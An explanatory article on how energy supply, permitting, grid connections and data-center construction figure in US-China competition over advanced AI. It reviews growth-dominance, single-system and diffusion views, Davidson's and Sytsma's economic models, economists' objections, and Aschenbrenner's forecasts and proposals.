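# Energy, permitting and data-center construction as national strategy for advanced AI

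## Two accounts of how AI could give one country the upper hand

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on data centers, buildings full of specialized computer chips that need a large and steady supply of electricity. Between 2024 and 2026, the governments of the United States and China both took steps to speed the construction of data centers and the power plants, power lines and factories that go with them. Supporters often describe these steps as part of a contest between the two countries, not only as energy or industrial policy.

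How much the construction matters to that contest depends on how AI would turn into national power. Some people expect AI to work through the whole economy, by making one country's industry grow faster than everyone else's. Others expect a single model or weapon that rivals do not have to be decisive. Skeptics doubt that either kind of lead would last.

### Growth, or a single system

On the growth-dominance view (the growth view), AI makes a country dominant by making its economy and industry grow faster than those of its rivals. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the arrival of very capable AI, explains how this could happen, starting with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do and, with robots, the physical work too. A country with AGI could spend its output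 on making more workers, because these would be chips and robots rather than people, who take twenty years to raise. More workers make more output, which pays for more workers, so growth speeds up instead of holding at a few percent a year. The country that starts with the larger economy pulls further ahead with each round.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough to let its holder "achieve complete world domination". The obvious route to such a lead is military. Forethought argues that a country might also get there through economic growth, without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm. Forethought concedes that the argument is speculative, and most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth by much. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, defines the idea more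 strictly, as a regime in which economic feedback keeps widening a leader's lead until rivals can no longer contest it. In Sytsma's simulations, an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI, is enough to produce that regime. Wide use of AI can also produce it, by yielding experience that improves the technology and profits that pay for more infrastructure.

If the growth view is right, the scarce things are physical resources (electricity, chips, factory space and robots) and permission to build. A government that holds this view should want more of all of them soon, spread across the economy.

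The single-system view holds that the advantage comes from one frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) or one AI-enabled weapon that rivals lack. This account involves fewer steps than the other. A laboratory or a state builds the system first, the system gives it some overwhelming capability almost at once, and it uses that capability, or threatens to, before others can build their own. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to the US Senate by Mitre, a vice president of RAND, described this possibility as a "wonder weapon". Its example was an AI so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's computer defenses that its owner could strike first and leave the victim unable to strike back in kind. On this view, industrial capacity, such as the size of the owner's steel industry, matters little. The advantage depends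 on being first and keeping the system from others, so people who hold this view tend to favor secrecy and denying chips to rivals, and some propose a single concentrated state project.

Mitre treated the wonder weapon and a broader shift in the instruments of national power as separate problems, and planned for both. In principle, a country need not choose between the two views, but they differ on what it loses if a spy copies its best model. Under the single-system view it may lose everything, while under the growth view the thief still has to obtain the power stations, chips and factories, which takes years. According to an OpenAI paper on international security, the historical record favors the slower kind of change, since general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

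### The case that leads erode

The diffusion position is a third answer. Its holders see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. They think it has uses in almost every trade, that its benefits spread, and that its early leaders lose their edge. As Sytsma describes the position, the open question is how fast rivals will catch up as they invest, imitate and shift resources.

Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century by adopting technology developed elsewhere. Forethought, which otherwise defends the growth view, finds this kind of catch-up the most convincing objection to it and gives recent examples from AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American companies' training techniques. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model was enough to make similar systems easier to reproduce. Foreign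 customers who buy access to a model can also train their own models on its answers, and those who import a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

Commercial pressure would also spread the technology abroad. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American companies would therefore compete to sell abroad, and foreign factories would end up making many of the new machines. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. This gives people who hold the growth view a reason to want export controls too, which makes it harder to sort policies neatly between the two accounts.

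The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the fullest case for explaining national power in terms of the diffusion of technology. He argues against the theory of leading sectors, which holds that a great power rises by inventing first and then monopolizing innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, likens that theory to a sprint and Ding's alternative to a marathon. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024) summarizes Ding's argument that long-run growth comes from adopting general-purpose technologies across many sectors, and that countries rise by adopting them more widely than others do. *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* (Ding 2024) ties success to how well a country's institutions fit the needs of a new technology. On this view,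 the question for AI is whether a small manufacturer far from any technology hub can use it, and the competition runs over decades.

ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* reports Ding's finding that China is considerably worse at spreading technology through its economy than mainstream accounts suggest. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, says in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that there is a race to apply AI across the economy as well as a race to build stronger models, and that China concentrates on applying it. Both can be true, since a government can push adoption hard precisely because adoption has been slow.

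"Diffusion" has two meanings in this debate. Ding is mostly concerned with spread inside a country, from the inventors to everybody else, and a country that manages this well gains on its rivals. The objection to the growth view concerns spread between countries, which narrows the gap. Someone can accept Ding's history and still think that a country which adopts AI widely will pull permanently ahead. The growth view and the diffusion position disagree about whether AGI would behave like earlier general-purpose technologies. Electricity never did research or built power stations by itself, but AGI by definition could do the equivalent, which might let the leader's advantage compound. It might equally help the followers, who could use their own AI to catch up.

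### What data centers do and how much electricity they use

Data centers are used both to train AI models and to run them. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers until the model has picked up the patterns in a vast amount of text, images or code. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. The distinction has some bearing on the argument about national power, because producing a single extraordinary system takes a great deal of training capacity in one place, while an economy that uses AI everywhere needs capacity to run models every day. But the same buildings can often be used for both, so a new data center is seldom enough by itself to show which purpose its backers had in mind.

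Both jobs run around the clock. Training continues through the night, as do requests from users in other time zones, and the chips are so expensive that their owner loses money whenever they sit idle. According to the IEA, an AI data center's load also repeatedly swings by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, and operators are turning to batteries to smooth this out. To ensure a reliable supply, operators who generate their own power from gas have to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center needs.

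Two kinds of unit appear in every discussion of the subject. Power is the rate at which something uses electricity at a given moment. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time, and for whole countries the usual unit is the terawatt-hour, which equals a thousand gigawatt-hours. A data center that draws one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year therefore uses

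1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 GWh = 8.76 TWh.

Japan uses slightly under 950 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, based on an IEA comparison, so one such data center would use a little less than 1% as much as Japan. The United Kingdom's electricity demand peaks at about 45 gigawatts. The British engineering institution's post *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed British data centers could together need 50 gigawatts, five more than that peak.

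Data centers of this size are new. According to the IEA, a traditional data center draws 10 to 25 megawatts, while a large AI data center can draw more than 100, using as much electricity as 100,000 households. The largest now under construction could use as much as two million households, or about two gigawatts at the same rate. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, puts the projected capacity of 93 large AI sites at around 50 gigawatts in total, an average of slightly more than half a gigawatt each. Such figures are upper limits, because developers never build some of the projects they announce, and operators often request a larger connection than they need at first, then add servers over time.

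Data centers consumed 485 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2025, according to the IEA. That is equivalent to a constant 55 gigawatts, and less than 2% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours the world used that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Data-center demand rose by 17% in 2025, and demand from AI-focused data centers by 50%. In the spring of 2026, the agency projected data-center demand of 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, about 3% of world demand. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published that November, raised the projection to roughly 1,000, as Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported. The newer projection comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but excludes pledges not backed by firm policy.

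The 2030 figure is uncertain. The IEA finds that the energy an AI needs for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as video generation and long tasks for AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. Both trends are fast, and they have opposite effects on electricity demand. Construction also depends on borrowed money, and therefore on investor confidence. Three percent of global demand would be manageable if it were spread evenly, but data centers cluster, and a cluster can outgrow the local grid long before the world runs short of electricity.

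### Permits, environmental reviews and grid connections

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that a company can have a data center running in two to three years, but that the power plants and lines to supply it usually take longer to plan and build. Much of the policy argument is about the steps between planning a data center and powering it.

A permit is official permission to build or operate something. One project may need several permits from local, regional and national authorities, each covering a different matter, such as land use, air pollution or water.

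Officials complete an environmental review, a study of how a project would affect its surroundings, before they decide whether to approve the project. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of their major actions, which can include issuing a permit. Under NEPA, an agency must examine the harm but does not have to choose the least harmful option.

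A grid connection is the link between a power plant or a large consumer and the electricity network, including the studies and agreements needed before it is built. Engineers check whether existing lines and plants can handle the new plant or consumer, and the parties agree on which upgrades it needs and who pays for them. A consumer big enough to need its own studies and upgrades, such as a large data center, is called a large load. Some American developers, tired of waiting for a connection, have turned to on-site gas generators, though the IEA notes that gas turbines are also in short supply.

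### Fitting a view without following from it

A government that believed in the growth view would build power lines and shorten the wait for permits, but a government might do both for other reasons. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* attributes rising demand to industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning as well as to data centers. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that US consumption will rise by close to 2% a year until 2030. Data centers are a major cause of that rise, but only one of several. Governments also want secure energy supplies. Evans (2026) explains in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* that after the war in the Middle East disrupted gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, many countries took up electrification to protect themselves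 from the next shock. Together with the ordinary politics of jobs and electricity bills, these motives are enough to explain a new transmission line without assuming that a government seeks world domination.

The single-system view can also explain some of this construction, because a frontier model needs a very large data center and the power to run it. A policy's fit with one view is therefore weak evidence that the view motivated it. If a government planned a grid program before the AI boom, at least the program's origin needs another explanation. Other useful evidence includes whether the electricity and chips go to one laboratory or to thousands of firms, and what reasons officials gave when they acted. The strongest evidence comes from cases where a government accepted a loss that its other motives would not justify, such as giving up profitable exports to keep a rival's industry small.

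## Models in which the larger industrial base pulls ahead

On the growth view, AGI would let a larger economy keep pulling away from a smaller one. Economies do not behave this way now. They have doubled in size roughly every 30 years, and when two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both grew at the same rate, it would still be eight times the size in a century. In an August 2025 Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Tom Davidson gives a reason to think AGI would end this pattern.

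### Davidson's argument

Davidson assumes that output pays for more AI and robot labor, which produces more output in turn, so the growth rate itself rises. He also assumes that a country's growth depends on its own output, so a larger economy always grows faster than a smaller one. If both assumptions hold, the largest economy eventually produces more than 99% of world output.

Davidson draws his growth curves from this equation:

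Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years since the start, and k is a constant for how strongly output feeds back into growth. Under the equation, the growth rate at any moment equals k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If two countries start with outputs of 30 and 20, in whatever unit, and k is 1/600, the larger initially grows at 5% a year and the smaller at 3.3%.

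| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| 15 | 120 | 40 | 3 |
| 18 | 300 | 50 | 6 |

The formula puts the larger country's output at infinity in year 20 and the smaller country's at 60. Real output can't become infinite, so the formula can hold only until energy, materials or the limits of technology slow growth, and the size of the final lead depends on how late that happens. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to make up the vast majority of the world economy. He finds it plausible that the most advanced technology possible would allow output to double in weeks.

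Davidson then raises four objections to his own argument. The first is that countries trade, so growth in one raises growth in its partners, and the relevant unit is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with the other three quarters, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without trading with them. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Davidson thinks the United States might also get there by itself, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (A share of a quarter cannot grow eightfold, so the calculation uses the ratio of American output to everyone else's. Raising that ratio from 1:3 to 8:3 gives a share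 of 73%.) White House economists use the same precedent in a paper on a second "Great Divergence". The precedent is a problem for the growth view because Britain's lead did not last. Sytsma notes that other countries copied British machinery despite active efforts to stop them.

No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would hurt. The United States could not produce advanced chips without rediscovering the expertise of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third. A country that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half after it, and merely threatening a break might win it a favorable trade deal. He adds that if output is doubling every year, or every week, the country soon recovers the loss. In his equation the growth rate is proportional to output,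 so cutting output to a third also cuts the growth rate to a third and triples the wait for the explosive phase. A country whose output already doubles every few weeks might lose little time, but one growing at 5% a year would lose decades.

Diffusion is the objection that worries Davidson most. A government that blocked its companies' foreign sales to prevent diffusion would have a smaller economy but a larger share of the world economy. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this, and thinks that impoverishing friendly democracies for the sake of dominance would offend many Americans. He thinks it could still happen if the United States and its allies extended their chip export controls until authoritarian countries fell behind for good, or if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy.

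The last objection is that if 51 of 100 equal partners can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to form the bloc. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop half of it from breaking away.

Even a complete victory might be temporary, since the leader's growth would stop at the limits of technology and other countries would eventually reach the same limits. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and the Forethought essay argues that a country could make its lead permanent by claiming the rest while it was far ahead.

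### Whether followers could copy fast enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks Davidson concedes too much on diffusion. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he had already argued from historical cases that a lead could be decisive without any sudden jump in technology. He replies to Davidson that spying, leaks and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If the leader's AI makes progress at a hundred times the normal rate, a follower who needs a year to work out how a robot was built will have copied a design that is out of date by a century of normal progress. Kokotajlo also expects leaks to stop, because few people at a laboratory staffed by AI would know anything valuable to a rival.

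Davidson first answered that copying should speed up as much as inventing, since those who copy also have AI and start with clues. But he was imagining followers who had AI nearly as good as the leader's or could buy access to the leader's own AI, while Kokotajlo was imagining a leader several months into an intelligence explosion and followers who were not. Davidson then estimated that, at Kokotajlo's pace, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times more researchers, each thinking four times faster, which is a far bigger advantage than the United States has had over China in the last 70 years. He agreed that copying might be too slow in that case.

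Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about what would happen next, which depends a good deal on how quickly factories can make more factories. If the burst of software progress ends and factories then take many years to multiply, followers will get AI of about the same quality while most of the building is still to come. They won't catch up in time if the leader can acquire more than half of the world's useful machinery within months. Davidson also thinks that companies such as ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits, because the leader would find it much quicker to work with them than to replace them. Kokotajlo expects a sufficiently advanced AI to buy them, rob them or work around them. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Stanford economist Phil Trammell discusses the longer run and explains why full automation could end the catch-up growth of poorer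 countries.

### The industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is a period in which AI-directed factories and robots build more factories and robots, so that physical output grows faster and faster. *The industrial explosion*, another Forethought essay, divides it into three stages.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI tells them how. The essay estimates that this would double each worker's productivity and that better management would triple output again. Twice as many people would do manual work, since their desk jobs would be gone. Together these changes would raise output about tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and the machinery begins to reproduce itself, doubling about once a year at first. The third stage uses nanotechnology, very small machines that build things quickly because small things are faster to build.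 The essay bases its limit on the speed of growth on how fast animals reproduce. In good conditions, a rat population doubles in about six weeks and a fruit fly population in days.

The estimate of a one-year doubling time comes from two calculations. American manufacturing produces goods each year worth a little under half the value of its buildings and equipment, so if it made only more factories, it could double in size in about two years. Superhuman management might halve that. The second calculation divides the cost of a humanoid robot by the wages of the worker it replaces, which gives about five months, or one to two years after allowing for bottlenecks. Both results are little more than order-of-magnitude guesses, and the most recent doubling of the world's robot population took six years.

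Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, offers a more careful estimate. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) concludes from American industry data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Binder uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The first part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that these tables can be used to calculate how fast the whole stock of machines and buildings could reproduce itself if labor were no longer scarce. The third part adds changes such as cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and finds a doubling time of four to eight months. These growth rates are upper limits, because a country that consumes some of its output reinvests less, and construction delays reduce growth more as growth gets faster.

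The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* contains the most telling result for energy policy. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything other industries supply along the way. The essential industry with the longest payback time limits how fast the economy can keep growing. With current technology, that industry is energy production. If Binder is right, a government that held the growth view would have a stronger reason to build power stations than the needs of data centers alone.

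A thought experiment in Davidson's essay shows how sensitive such conclusions are to the doubling time. A company with a monopoly on frontier AI spends $1 trillion on machinery and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its machinery doubles every month, the company finishes with $512 trillion of it, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. If the machinery doubles once a year, the company finishes with about $1.7 trillion. Davidson thought monthly doubling unlikely immediately after AGI, though he later judged it more plausible for the stronger AI that would follow an intelligence explosion. He and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling, and whether authoritarian states would have an advantage in reaching it, in Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*

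### Why many economists doubt it

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, two growth economists at Stanford, have the most developed case for slower growth. They treat production as a chain of interdependent tasks, so output is limited by the weak links, the tasks people do badly or slowly. The idea goes back to the "O-ring" theory of development, named after the faulty part that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's favorite evidence: a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Over that period, the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so on the weak-link reasoning an infinite supply of it would make the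 country only about 2% richer.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that machine productivity at individual tasks has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than human productivity, so automating a task speeds up its productivity growth. Markus' Academy's summary of their Princeton talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation. But as more tasks are automated, each task still done by people limits total output more. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth speeds up only after automation has reached the vast majority of the weak links.

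The resulting forecasts differ greatly from Davidson's. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Jones and Tonetti's paper forecasts output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100. In their much faster scenario, where every task improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even this is too slow and predicts at least 30%, mainly on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones considers.

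Much of this disagreement is about timing. Davidson assumes that AI and robots can do everything, which leaves no human weak links. Computers never came close to doing everything, so their history is a poor test of his conclusion, though a better test of how long partial automation can last. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) locates the difficulty in physical work and argues that if even one essential physical task cannot be automated at any price, the economy will keep needing human labor, however much computing power it has. By contrast, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews the literature, cites work by Davidson and colleagues in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks, provided that automation moves through the remaining tasks quickly enough.

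The disagreement predates the current models. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) weighed nine objections to the idea that AI could speed up growth about tenfold, including regulation. Some of the dispute also comes from using GDP to measure growth. As an industry gets more productive, its prices fall and it shrinks as a share of the economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore separates GDP from physical expansion, meaning more buildings, machines and manufactured goods, and finds that physical expansion could be enormous whatever happened to GDP. Physical expansion is probably the more useful measure for a contest between states, since a country can turn steel and robots into weapons whether or not its measured GDP grows much.

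### RAND's model of a widening gap

Sytsma's model for RAND tracks three gaps between two blocs, a leader and a follower, without assuming that bigger economies grow faster. The technology gap (x) is the difference in how much a unit of labor, human or AI, produces. The deployment gap (z) is the difference in how much AI labor is at work in the economy. The hardware gap (h) covers the chips, data centers and energy needed to run the AI. The income gap (y) follows from these three. All are logarithms of ratios, so zero means parity and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much.

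The leader begins with a head start. After it fades, the gaps change as follows:

dx/dt = λx·x + β·(whichever is smaller, z or h)

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h), with the last term only when z is larger than h

dh/dt = μ·y + λh·h

The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λ means that the gap closes through imitation and catch-up investment; at −0.14, it halves in about five years. The other parameters describe feedback. Using AI widely yields experience that improves it (β), and better AI is easier to deploy (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ). A hardware shortage limits deployment, to a degree set by τ.

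A lead can widen if λx is positive, because better AI then speeds up the improvement of AI and the technology gap reinforces itself. This is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. A lead can also widen if λx is negative but hardware is plentiful, because the use and improvement of AI can still drive each other faster than imitation closes the gap. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel, and it occurs when βρ is greater than λx·λz.

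The third route matters most for construction. When hardware is scarce, only the AI that a country has the hardware to run does any work, so h takes the place of z in the first equation. If investment also responds quickly, the income gap is simply x + h. The gaps then widen when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The left side is the strength of the loop in which income buys hardware, hardware puts more AI to work, and the experience improves the technology, while the right side is the strength of the forces that close the gaps. If β = 0.3, λx = −0.15, λh = −0.25 and μ = 0.05, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is −0.15 × −0.20 = 0.030, so the follower catches up. If μ is 0.10 instead, the left side is 0.030 and the right side is −0.15 × −0.15 = 0.0225, so the leader pulls away.

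The tipping point in this example is a μ of about 0.083. Sytsma set the range for μ to match extra AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP a year, with the upper end representing a wartime mobilization. By that mapping, the leader would need to spend about an extra 8% of GDP a year. If learning from experience were much stronger, with β at 1, about 3% would be enough.

Even after crossing the line, a leader pulls ahead slowly. With μ at 0.10, the two equations imply that the gaps eventually grow by about 2.3% a year. The gaps are measured in logarithms, so a leader 30% richer than its rival would take around 30 years to become 69% richer. That advantage would last, but it falls far short of one country outgrowing the world.

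### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. About 20% of the runs converged, with the follower on course to catch up. About half reached a 100-fold income gap. At that ratio, a leader investing a tenth of its income in hardware would spend ten times the follower's GDP on it every year. In the remaining runs, the gap widened slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

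Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion. The hardware-reinvestment loop produced 80 (4%), and the development flywheel, which tends to run short of hardware early, produced just 2. Sytsma gives a median time to the 100-fold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. The fastest run with an intelligence explosion took three years.

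These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx. Sytsma drew λx evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had a positive λx, which means an intelligence explosion. A positive λx makes the gaps widen under almost every other setting, so little more than a third of the runs could have converged. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without an intelligence explosion, more than half converged and about 5% reached the 100-fold gap. Reweighting the runs to give an intelligence explosion a one-in-five chance would lower the share that reach the 100-fold gap from 50% to about 20%.

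The upper limit of 0.50 comes from multiplying several guesses. Sytsma starts with an estimate that AI software is improving at a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year and assumes that automated research would make this four times faster, adding three times the current rate. Sytsma also assumes that half of software progress would count toward general technology, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the extra speed after others had copied what they could. Multiplying 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 gives 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.50.

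Recent evidence on whether λx could be positive is mixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews estimates of r, which is above 1 when the growth of automated research labor outweighs the increasing difficulty of new discoveries. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. The gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to set off an intelligence explosion, but those from newer systems are probably getting close. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists inputs that could hold research back, including human judgment, data and computing power for experiments. Even if λx is positive, it may not stay positive for the 20 years the model assumes.

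The 100-fold gap also depends on growth that Jones and Tonetti doubt. Starting from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open that gap in 20 years. Growth in their fastest scenario reaches 13% a year only in 2040. If the leader grew at that rate for 20 years and its rival did not grow at all, the leader would be about 12 times richer.

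Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. In "full-stack denial," the follower restricts the leader's access to computing hardware and slows its research and construction. In "ecosystem containment," it limits the leader's markets in other countries, for example through technical standards and procurement rules. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

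| Follower's policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Once an intelligence explosion is under way, even strong denial usually gains the follower only a year or so. Acting earlier raises the success rate of strong denial to about 25%. Without an intelligence explosion, strong denial works nearly every time, and about equally well across a range of early starting points, although that finding rests on only 80 or so runs. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but the results support this less clearly for runs without an intelligence explosion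 than for runs with one.

A follower can impose denial on a leader only if the follower controls something the leader depends on. With American chip controls, the country with the better chips is restricting the one without them. In Sytsma's terms, the controls are a leader's attempt to preserve its lead, which these tests did not cover.

### Who gains from faster construction

In the hardware loop, shorter waits for permits and grid connections would raise μ for the leader, because extra income would turn into working data centers sooner. They would make λh more negative for the follower, because it would close the hardware gap faster. Sytsma based the range for λh on building times, which are 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data center. In the worked example with μ at 0.10, the leader was pulling away. If faster building moved the follower's λh from −0.25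 to −0.35, the two sides of the condition would become 0.030 and 0.0375, and the gap would close.

So faster construction favors whichever side manages it, and if both manage it equally the direction of the contest stays the same. This is easier to see after rearranging the condition, for a negative λx and ignoring minus signs:

μ / λh > λx / (β + λx)

Whether the follower catches up depends only on the ratio of μ to λh. In the example, the right side is one third, and the left side is 0.2 when the follower catches up and 0.4 when the leader pulls away. Doubling both μ and λh doesn't change the ratio, so an American permitting reform that China matched would speed up construction in both countries without changing which of them gained on the other.

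A one-time burst of building adds to the leader's head start. In the simulations, a longer head start made the gaps larger but did not make convergence rarer. When capital adjusted quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%, while the share that converged stayed near 20%. To change whether the gap widens or closes, a government has to keep building faster than its rival.

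The model probably understates how much data centers help the leader's research. For simplicity, Sytsma left out any direct effect of hardware on technology, so data centers improve AI only through the experience of using it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that experiments and training runs might need large amounts of computing power. If they do, faster construction would also help determine whether λx is positive, which matters far more in the model than μ or λh.

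It is also unclear which country leads, because Sytsma combines chips, data centers and energy into one measure of hardware, and a country can be ahead in one and behind in another. Sytsma thinks that China's record of building infrastructure and putting technology to use at scale could give it an advantage even without the best models. The size of that advantage depends on which part of the hardware is scarce. If chips limit the training of large models while electricity limits their everyday use, new power stations would greatly help everyday use but do little for training.

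## Plans that expect a single AI system to decide

In Sytsma's simulations, a leader that had an intelligence explosion typically needed about ten years to become a hundred times richer than its rival. People who hold the single-system view expect the contest to end much sooner. They think the outcome depends on which country has the best model during one short period, so that a new power station helps only if it is ready in time to train that model. Three documents from 2024 and 2025 set out what governments should do if this is right, although all three also contain arguments about the economy.

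### A race to superintelligence

*Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, bases its forecasts on a few trends. Aschenbrenner estimated that the compute behind leading models was roughly tripling each year and that better algorithms were adding about as much again. Together, these trends multiply a model's effective compute by ten each year, or by 10,000 in four years. On this basis he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He wrote that hundreds of millions of AGIs could then do AI research and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, which would lead to superintelligence, AI much smarter than any person.

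If progress ran at ten times the normal rate, even a short lead would be valuable, for the reason Kokotajlo gives. Aschenbrenner compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he puts the American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. At the faster rate, a lead of two or three years would produce the same gap. But the factor of ten is an estimate for software. The coalition already had its aircraft and missiles, whereas a country with only the designs for better weapons would still have to manufacture them. Aschenbrenner is not a pure example of the single-system view, because he expects robots and factories to multiply after superintelligence arrives and writes of a "decisive economic and military advantage". He is closer to that view in expecting the model to come before the industry.

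That order explains his emphasis on secrecy. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Algorithmic secrets are the methods for training it, which an employee can memorize and take elsewhere. In the essay *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner concedes that the theft of a 2024 model's weights would do little harm, but he wants protection in place before AGI. He considers the algorithmic secrets more urgent because laboratories are already developing them. He thinks that no company can withstand a determined state's spies and that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers working in a secure facility. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) compares the necessary security to that of Los Alamos, the New Mexico town that the wartime atomic bomb project built and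 kept off maps.

Aschenbrenner still considers power supply important. He projected that the largest training cluster would draw about 1 gigawatt in 2026, 10 in 2028 and 100 in 2030. Running all year, the 2030 cluster would use 876 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of American electricity production. His 2026 figure was reasonable, since the largest data centers now under construction could draw about 2 gigawatts. His 2030 figure looks much too high, because the IEA projects that all the world's data centers will use only about 1,000 terawatt-hours that year.

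He also proposed supplying the 100 gigawatts with shale gas from around Pennsylvania. This would take about 1,200 new wells, which the 40 drilling rigs then working in the region could drill in ten months at three wells a month each. (The plan would also require gas turbines, which are now in short supply.) He thought the main obstacles were political. Climate commitments discouraged the use of gas, while environmental reviews under NEPA, utility regulation and the rules for transmission lines could stretch a few years' work into a decade. He called for broad deregulation even if the country chose solar, batteries or nuclear power over gas. Someone who held the growth view could have made the same case, since the two views support much the same policies on data centers and their power supply.

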